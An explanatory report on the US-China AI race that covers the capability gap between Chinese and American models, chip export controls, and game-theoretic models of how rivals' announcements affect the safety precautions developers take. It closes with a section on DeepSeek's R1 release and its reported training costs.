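# The US-China AI race and how rivals' announcements affect frontier development

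## What the AI race between the United States and China consists of

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China, through their companies and governments, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. In a 2017 plan, China's State Council set the goal of leading the world by 2030. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the competition has centred on large general-purpose models. Companies and officials on each side watch the other's statements, releases and budgets, and many cite the other side to justify their own speed. These announcements may change how fast anyone moves, or how much time remains for safety work, but such effects are harder to establish than the rhetoric suggests because most of the firms involved had other strong reasons to hurry.

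### Who competes, and for what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese ones include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and ByteDance (Seed). None of these is a state laboratory, but both governments influence them. The US government does so as a customer and through export rules. The Chinese government regulates which models companies may offer to the public and invests through "guidance funds", state-run vehicles that put public money into favoured industries. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* estimates that these funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

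People use "race" for three contests, which may have different leaders. The first is over capability, meaning which country has the best model. The second is over adoption, meaning how widely firms and households use AI. The United States is not obviously ahead in adoption. Stanford HAI ranks it 24th in the world for use of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population, while China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The third is over military use, where most of the evidence is secret. In this report, "race" means the contest over capability, because frontier developers' announcements are mostly about capability.

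Politicians often call it an arms race. In the strict sense that term describes states that arm because the other side arms. Lewis Fry Richardson, the English physicist who turned the idea into mathematics, gave each state an equation of this form in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960):

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is a state's stock of arms and y is its rival's. The reaction coefficient k measures how strongly the state responds to its rival's arms, the cost coefficient a measures how much cost slows further arming, and g represents all the motives for arming that would remain if the rival had no arms. If the product of the two states' reaction coefficients exceeds the product of their cost coefficients, both stocks grow without limit.

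OpenAI would want a better model than Anthropic's even if China had no AI industry, because customers pay for better models and the revenue helps fund the next one. In the US-China race, that commercial motive belongs in g, the part of each side's effort that doesn't depend on the other. The race mixes commercial and strategic motives, and much of the disagreement about it is over the size of k, which measures how strongly each side responds to the other. If k is small, a Chinese announcement affects American speeches more than American training runs.

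The competitors repeatedly mention two goals, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and some are based on paid work. ASI is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. American executives talk freely about both, but observers disagree about whether China's leadership is racing towards ASI at all.

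The race can shorten two kinds of time that matter for safety. Testing time is how long a developer spends checking a finished model for dangers before releasing it, and a developer that fears being overtaken may cut it. Safety lead time is how long researchers and institutions have to prepare before a dangerous capability arrives. No single company controls it. It can shrink even if every developer tests for as long as before, because the whole field reaches the capability sooner.

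### What rivals announce and what they can check

In a race, an announcement is a public act from which rivals learn something. The four kinds are stated aims, spending plans, claimed results and released models. They differ mainly in how much rivals have to take on trust.

A rival can check almost nothing about a stated aim such as "we will build superintelligence." Economists call such statements cheap talk. The speaker loses nothing if they are false, so rivals have little reason to believe them. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same outcome, but rivals seldom do. The speaker may also be addressing investors or recruits rather than the foreign competitor.

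Spending plans are easy to announce, but rivals can verify more of them over time. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, an American data-centre venture, at the White House. Stanford HAI records the planned sum as between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, a range wide enough to make the announcement hard to falsify. Two months later China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies. When such a plan is announced, a rival can judge only whether the money plausibly exists. Later it can check building permits, power contracts, company accounts and satellite images. A finished data centre is a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive to perform if the claim behind it were false. It proves that its owner has compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, but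 not how good the resulting models will be.

Developers usually report results as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A rival can rerun the test only if it has access to the model. Stanford HAI describes cases in which models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported. It also recounts criticism that Meta had tuned variants of Llama 4 to climb a public ranking and may have trained on test questions, which Meta disputed. The tests also have faults. One review estimated that 42% of the questions flagged for checking in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. Claims about cost are even harder to check, because developers increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters in their models.

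A released model is the strongest evidence of the four, because a weak developer cannot fake a strong model that outsiders can test. How much outsiders learn depends on how the model is released. Users can only query a closed model through an interface the developer controls, but anyone can run, modify and dissect an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its trained parameters. Even then, outsiders cannot tell what the training cost or whether the developer is holding back something better. The standard example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which anyone could test even though nobody outside the company could audit its budget.

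### How far apart the two sides are

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, but Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". The measurements differ because they cover different abilities and because "months behind" has no single definition.

The broadest figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by four months on average. This is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, with exceptions such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI also compared the two countries directly, using data from 2023 to the end of 2025, and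 found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The longest lag was between GPT-4 and the first Chinese model to surpass it, in May 2024.

The drop from seven months to four may partly reflect China catching up, but the two calculations also use different rules for when a model has caught up. In the direct comparison, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if they scored within one index point of each other. In the 2026 comparison, it recalculated the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The score gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. Open models were eight index points below the frontier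 on average, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an eight-point gap corresponds to about seven months.

Models also improve in jumps, so the measured lag depends on which frontier model one counts from. In the newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 points out that counting from the frontier model just above the follower understates the lag, while counting from the one just below overstates it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index on its release in April 2026, which put it between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is five months counted from Gemini and more than eight counted from GPT-5. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both series and compare those.

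The true gap may be greater than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train them on, and that developers of closed models do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. However, it also notes that testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

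The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous ability, hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that on 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months before it. AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in this second result because it rests on fewer tests. AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

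AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the closed models to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same skills and no safeguards. The lag is therefore a way to measure safety lead time. A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. Two American models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2's four-month lag is measured against models from before those jumps. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

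Stanford HAI bases its "effectively closed" judgment on a different measure, the Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI reports the 39-point gap as a 2.7% lead, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came within five points of OpenAI's o1, the figure was close to 50%.

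The Arena measures what users like, and users can like an answer that is wrong. Many everyday prompts do not need a frontier model, so two models of quite different ability may please voters almost equally. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues (2025) suggesting that developers can improve their standing by adapting to the platform. The index and the cyber tests are better evidence of who could build a dangerous system first. A difference of a few months matters here because a developer that says it has no time for eight more weeks of testing is relying on some estimate of how close the rival is.

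The gap is much wider in private investment in AI, which Stanford HAI put at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures count financing such as venture capital and private equity. Stanford HAI points out that they omit China's government guidance funds, and by definition they also omit what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend out of their own revenue. The figures therefore show how much easier it is for an American AI company to raise outside capital, but they don't measure either country's total spending on AI.

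### Chips and export controls

The American advantage is clearest in compute, and US policy aims to preserve it. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required companies to get a licence before selling China the chips most useful for training large models or the machines for making them. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, which matters because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips, responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the department tightened its limits to cover those too.

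The second Trump administration made the export controls more negotiable. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but by August it was allowing sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved chips of that class from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, with conditions on volumes and customers, but excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The 2026 controls therefore vary by chip and customer rather than banning all sales. Beijing has also pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so an American licence does not guarantee a sale. Both governments have changed their policies often, so any statement about which chips may go to China needs a date.

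Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are consistent with this. It estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, took nearly seven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The export controls also make Chinese claims about compute harder to check. A developer that holds chips it was not supposed to get has strong reason to hide them, and one that wants the controls to look futile has a reason to understate how much compute it needed.

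## How knowledge of a rival's strength changes the care a developer takes

A developer that cannot audit its rival's chips or budget has to guess how strong that rival is. In formal models of risky races, better information about a rival makes the race safer only some of the time. A developer that knows it has a large lead can test for longer, but one that learns its rival is close may cut its testing further than it would have without that knowledge.

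### A race in which safety costs speed

Several later models build on an eight-page report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, described a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. (The journal *AI & Society* published the article version in 2016.) Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is

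score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind an existential disaster that destroys all the technology's value, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the same mathematics applies to lesser disasters.

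The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety altogether. If µ is 10, capabilities range up to 10 points, so a weak team will rarely catch a strong one that way and has little reason to try. If µ is 0.1, capabilities differ by at most 0.1 points, and the team that takes the least care will usually win.

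Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They did this under three assumptions about what the teams know.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team now shaves a small amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. Against that, the team was going to win with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

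s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety because they know they will probably lose unless they take risks. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win and don't want to destroy the prize. The equilibrium is s = c/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Writing Δ for the leader's lead, the leader chooses

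s = Δ/e

up to the ceiling of 1. This is the most safety the leader can afford before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to undercut it.

In one example, two teams have enmity of 0.5. Team A has capability 1.2 and team B has 0.9, so A's lead is 0.3 and it chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Its score is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. To beat that score, B would have to drop its own safety below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If B lets A win, B gets 0.5 whenever A avoids disaster, which happens 60% of the time, so its expected payoff is also 0.3. B therefore gains nothing by undercutting A, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If B's capability is 1.1 instead, A's lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. B loses in both cases, so its extra strength does harm only because A knows about it and gives up precautions to stay ahead.

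The table below comes from putting numbers into the formulas and averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

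Lowering enmity or raising µ never increases the risk. Adding teams usually does, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that condition, and the winner of a five-team race is seldom weak.

The result about information surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. The race is safest in every case when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing every team's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the other parameters. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger is that a weak team wins, which can happen only if every team is weak. As µ grows, the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. If all capabilities are public, the danger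 is a close second place, and its probability falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when capability matters a lot, but it can be safer when capability and enmity both matter little, as in the table's last row.

In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. This is no longer true of the race to build the next model, because developers test one another's releases within days and can roughly estimate the gap in months. If the 2013 paper's model is right, benchmarks and public rankings may make the race less safe by making it easier to follow.

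The model has limits that make it unwise to rely on it too heavily. It fixes capability in advance, so a team can speed up only by cutting safety, whereas a real developer alarmed by a rival can also buy more chips or hire more people. The model therefore applies to testing time but not to spending. Each team also chooses only once, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) observes, while more recent models let developers slow down and respond to each other over time. Finally, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, and much of the result about information depends on that assumption.

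### Decisiveness

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the rule that the highest score always wins. In their version two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology, with the same capabilities, safety levels and payoffs as before, but luck also plays a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then state 1 beats state 2 with probability

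P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. Decisiveness is how strongly a small performance lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With m = 1, a state that is 0.2 points ahead wins 55% of the time; with m = 6 it wins 77% of the time, and with m = 20 it wins 98% of the time. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model turns back into the older one.

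More decisive races are more dangerous over nearly all the values examined, because the benefit of cutting corners grows with decisiveness, m. For two evenly matched states, the formula implies that giving up 0.01 of safety raises the chance of winning by about 0.01 × m/4, which is half a percentage point at m = 2 and five points at m = 20.

Revealing capabilities can make both states more careful or less. If they discover that they are far apart, both have less reason to cut safety, since the leader is likely to win anyway and the laggard has little hope of catching up that way. If they discover that they are close, each sees that a small cut in safety could decide the race, and both make one. How much closeness matters depends on m. At m = 10, giving up 0.01 of safety raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, but by only about 0.07 points for a state whose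 score is already half a point ahead or behind. At m = 2 the two figures are 0.5 and 0.4, so learning that a rival is close hardly changes what a state gains by cutting safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from close rivals outweighs the danger from secrecy only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own, when m is above 6. Below 6, private knowledge is riskier, because a state that suspects it is weak keeps gambling when it might have learned that gambling was pointless or unnecessary. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, as in the older model. The crossover at 6 should not be treated as universal, though. At the same values of µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors give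 a risk of about 49% under both public and private knowledge, so the gap between the two must close again as m becomes very large.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for something that works and high when they are improving an existing technology. By that standard, the race to release the next large language model is fairly decisive, because developers have a method that works and a good idea of what more compute will do. The race to superintelligence is harder to place, since no one has shown which method will produce it.

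The atomic bomb is their historical example of a change in decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast the remaining work accurately, and it proceeded with less attention to safety. The pattern fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised the urgency by itself.

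Two other historical examples illustrate how information can affect a race. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have stayed out of the race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute partly to everyone being able to see how far ahead the nuclear powers are. South Africa, by contrast, built its bombs in secret from the 1970s and set off no race, because its rivals did not know how far it had progressed. Emery-Xu and colleagues class South Africa as a case of a small gap with a capable leader, which is a strained description of a country with at most six bombs facing two superpowers. The examples show that the mechanism is plausible but do not test it, because the researchers picked them after building the model.

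Several of their extensions bear more directly on AI. In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer in second place also releases powerful systems. In an extension where both states' precautions count towards overall safety, both take less care. This is the usual problem with a public good, since each state's caution slows only itself while its rival shares the benefit. The risk is highest when the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, which seems closer to the situation of American and Chinese developers than the basic model is.

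Emery-Xu and his co-authors also let the states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds it less will cut more corners, which leads its more cautious rival to cut some too. Citing research on military casualties, they suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less than democracies do. Applying this to China and AI is an assumption. Chinese officials would also become less cautious if they believed that American companies care less about disasters than they themselves do.

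### The laggard that gambles

In both models, a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one when capabilities are public and the race is decisive. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reached a more complicated answer in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

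If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is so weak that it could hardly win even by taking risks, the laggard avoids risks until it catches up. A race with one state clearly behind is then safer than a close one. But if the states are bitter enemies and the laggard is not far behind, it deploys the technology before it is safe. The shared risk then falls when the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble to have a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck may not risk disqualification by cutting across the track, and runners far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may decide that a short cut is the only way to win.

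A leader may also become less careful if it expects a frustrated laggard to launch something dangerous. It may launch its own version early, both to win and to keep the laggard's version out of use. American developers often argue similarly that a less careful Chinese competitor would otherwise get there first. In the model, launching early for this reason can make sense for the leader and still leave everybody worse off than if both had waited.

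The disagreement with the earlier models comes largely from the option to wait. In the race that Armstrong and his co-authors described, tied teams can improve their position only by cutting safety, so they cut it to zero. If states can wait and keep learning, one that has caught up has something to lose by rushing. So a lag of four to eight months between the best Chinese and American models could be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether the laggard thinks it can still win and how much it would hate to lose.

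Stafford and his co-authors also found that risk compensation can offset part of the benefit of safety research. If a technology becomes safer at each level of performance, a state may respond by using a more powerful and more dangerous version than it would have dared to use before. Past a certain level of safety, this effect disappears and further research lowers the total risk. That level is lower when rivals are more hostile, because they were already willing to use dangerous versions and have less room to increase their risk-taking. Extra lead time for safety research may therefore reduce the danger by less than the research itself would suggest.

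### A race played for money

There is very little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired online volunteers and had them play rival companies in a technology race. The game derives from an idealised race that Han and other colleagues analysed in *To regulate or not* (2019).

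In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so it ran for nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Players also earned a small number of points in each round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player more in any single round, whatever the rival did.

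At the end of the game, a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this was a cap multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The cap was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 90% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything. Losers always kept their earnings from the rounds.

These rules gave a large reward for a small lead. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other does the same, they tie and each ends up with 59 points. If the other chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points, before accounting for the risk of losing them. Even under the 90% cap, one Unsafe round out of nine creates only a 10% chance of that loss, so the expected total is about 99. Choosing Unsafe often makes much less sense under the higher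 caps. If both players chose Unsafe in all nine rounds at the 90% cap, each could expect about 7 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed data from 338 of them, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. About 58% of those choices were Unsafe. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. But the rate of Unsafe choices was 56% under both caps, and the choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe moves.

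The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing that many players didn't behave as the original theory predicted. Players with this cap chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. This comparison is weaker than one between groups tested at the same time, because the researchers collected the 10% data months later and from a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the group with the 10% cap and 23% of the group with the 60% cap. The differences between the caps were no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other personal traits.

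The headline findings come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing that their predictions had failed. Such patterns can be real, but an analyst who can choose among many regressions is more likely to find one by chance. The strongest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the two fullest regressions, the rival's previous Unsafe choice had a coefficient of 0.64 or 0.61, depending on whether the regression also included the player's first move. A coefficient of about 0.6 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. For a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average, seeing the rival choose Unsafe would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

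Simpler regressions gave coefficients of 0.86 and 0.83, which multiply the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.3. The mixed-effects regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe, gave a coefficient of only 0.28. This multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The drop suggests that part of the larger effect comes from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks all along, rather than from one player reacting to the other.

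The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In one of the full regressions, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just played Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). In the simpler regressions the coefficient had the opposite sign, so players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. This is partly because being ahead seemed to go with more Unsafe choices among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The regressions leave most of the variation between rounds unexplained.

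Fernández Domingos and Han then tried to explain the behaviour with a small evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The four strategies were always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copied the rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies players copy, the model favours always playing Unsafe at the 10% cap, starting Unsafe and then copying the rival at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying the rival at 90%. In the version that best fits the experiment, however, payoffs influence copying only weakly and strategies often change at random, which means that real players were much less consistent than the theory predicts.

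The experiment supports a limited claim about the US-China race, that people who see a rival take a risk may become more likely to take one too. A player who chose Unsafe could lose only their own winnings. A frontier developer that skips tests may harm people who never chose to race, and the experiment cannot show whether that would make the developer more or less careful. The players were individuals competing for £2, without boards, regulators or customers. Every group also faced the same competition, so the study cannot isolate the effect of racing by comparing players who had a rival with players who did not. The most important difference for a report about announcements is that players saw each other's actual moves and had no way to boast, bluff or promise to slow down.

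### True, false and unverifiable announcements

None of these models contains an announcement either. Emery-Xu and his co-authors assume that capabilities are known or unknown from the start, and leave the choice to reveal or hide them for future work. One can still use their results to predict an announcement's effect by treating it as a change in what rivals know.

In the earlier example, team A has capability 1.2 and races team B, with enmity at 0.5 and the highest score winning. If A knows only its own strength, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. Then B releases a model that anyone can test. If the release shows that B's capability is 0.9, A cuts its safety to 0.6 and the risk doubles to 40%. If it shows 1.1, the risk rises to 80%. But if B has 0.7 or less, A can be completely safe and still win. A true announcement thus makes A less careful when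 its lead is smaller than 0.4 and more careful when its lead is larger. In a less decisive race, learning that B is close would raise the risk less. In the model by Stafford and his co-authors, A's proof of its own lead may also push B into a gamble if B is hostile and only slightly behind.

A false announcement has the same effect as a true one for as long as rivals believe it. Suppose B has a capability of 0.7 but convinces A that it has 1.1. A cuts its safety to 0.2 to protect a lead that was never in danger, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80%. The boast also harms B, which still loses the race and now will probably suffer the disaster too. B would do much better to understate its strength. If it has 1.1 and A believes the figure is 0.7, A will choose complete safety and B can overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.9. So in this model a developer has reason to hide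 its strength, and exaggeration helps only if it persuades the rival to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe Soviet claims about missiles in the late 1950s as an attempt to do this that backfired. The models leave out boasts aimed at investors or recruits.

If an announcement is cheap talk, rivals should ignore it, so each still knows only its own strength. In that condition, the greatest danger comes from a developer that thinks it is weak. Verification would help in a race of low decisiveness, because some laggards would learn that cutting corners is futile, but it could do harm in a highly decisive race between close rivals.

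An unverifiable statement can still change rivals' behaviour if it changes what they believe about the race, rather than about the speaker. In an August 2023 working paper, Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk, because developers who believe it will overestimate how much they gain by cutting corners. When a chief executive declares that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, rivals learn nothing about the company's models. But if they believe the declaration, they will think that a small lead does more to decide the race (greater decisiveness) and that losing would be worse (greater enmity). In these models of the race, greater enmity never makes developers more careful, and greater decisiveness almost never does.

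## DeepSeek's R1 release in January 2025 and the American response

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that American companies could download and test. A week later Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company before it. American executives and politicians also began to cite DeepSeek when explaining their plans, though most of those plans predated R1.

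### What DeepSeek published and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with an early version of o1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had published in late December. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes the training method. The model makes 16 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average of the 16. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without the usual first step of showing the model worked solutions. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

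DeepSeek published the trained parameters of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, but it did not release its training data or training code. The release gave American rivals evidence of DeepSeek's strength and most of the information they needed to match it.

The paper compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
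|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, somewhat behind in science and code editing, and far behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two models' scores don't come from the same test runs. By 24 January, users of the Arena had voted R1 into a tie for first place with o1 and a Google model in the ranking that adjusts for writing style.

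The widely quoted cost of under $6 million is for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total is $5.576 million. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Because it is an estimate of rental costs, it also does not show what DeepSeek paid for its staff or cluster.

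DeepSeek disclosed the cost of turning V3 into R1 only in a later version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. That stage took 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. V3's training cost and this sum still total less than $6 million, but many people compared DeepSeek's spending with the wrong costs. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put DeepSeek's figure at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent to develop o1, which compares the cost of one company's final training run with another's development costs.

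Outsiders could test part of the claim. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or word fragment). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed for training as six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens. For V3's reported 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar calculation and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. DeepSeek's figure is therefore plausible for a model of this size if the company reported the number of tokens honestly, which outsiders could not check.

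### Investors and spending plans

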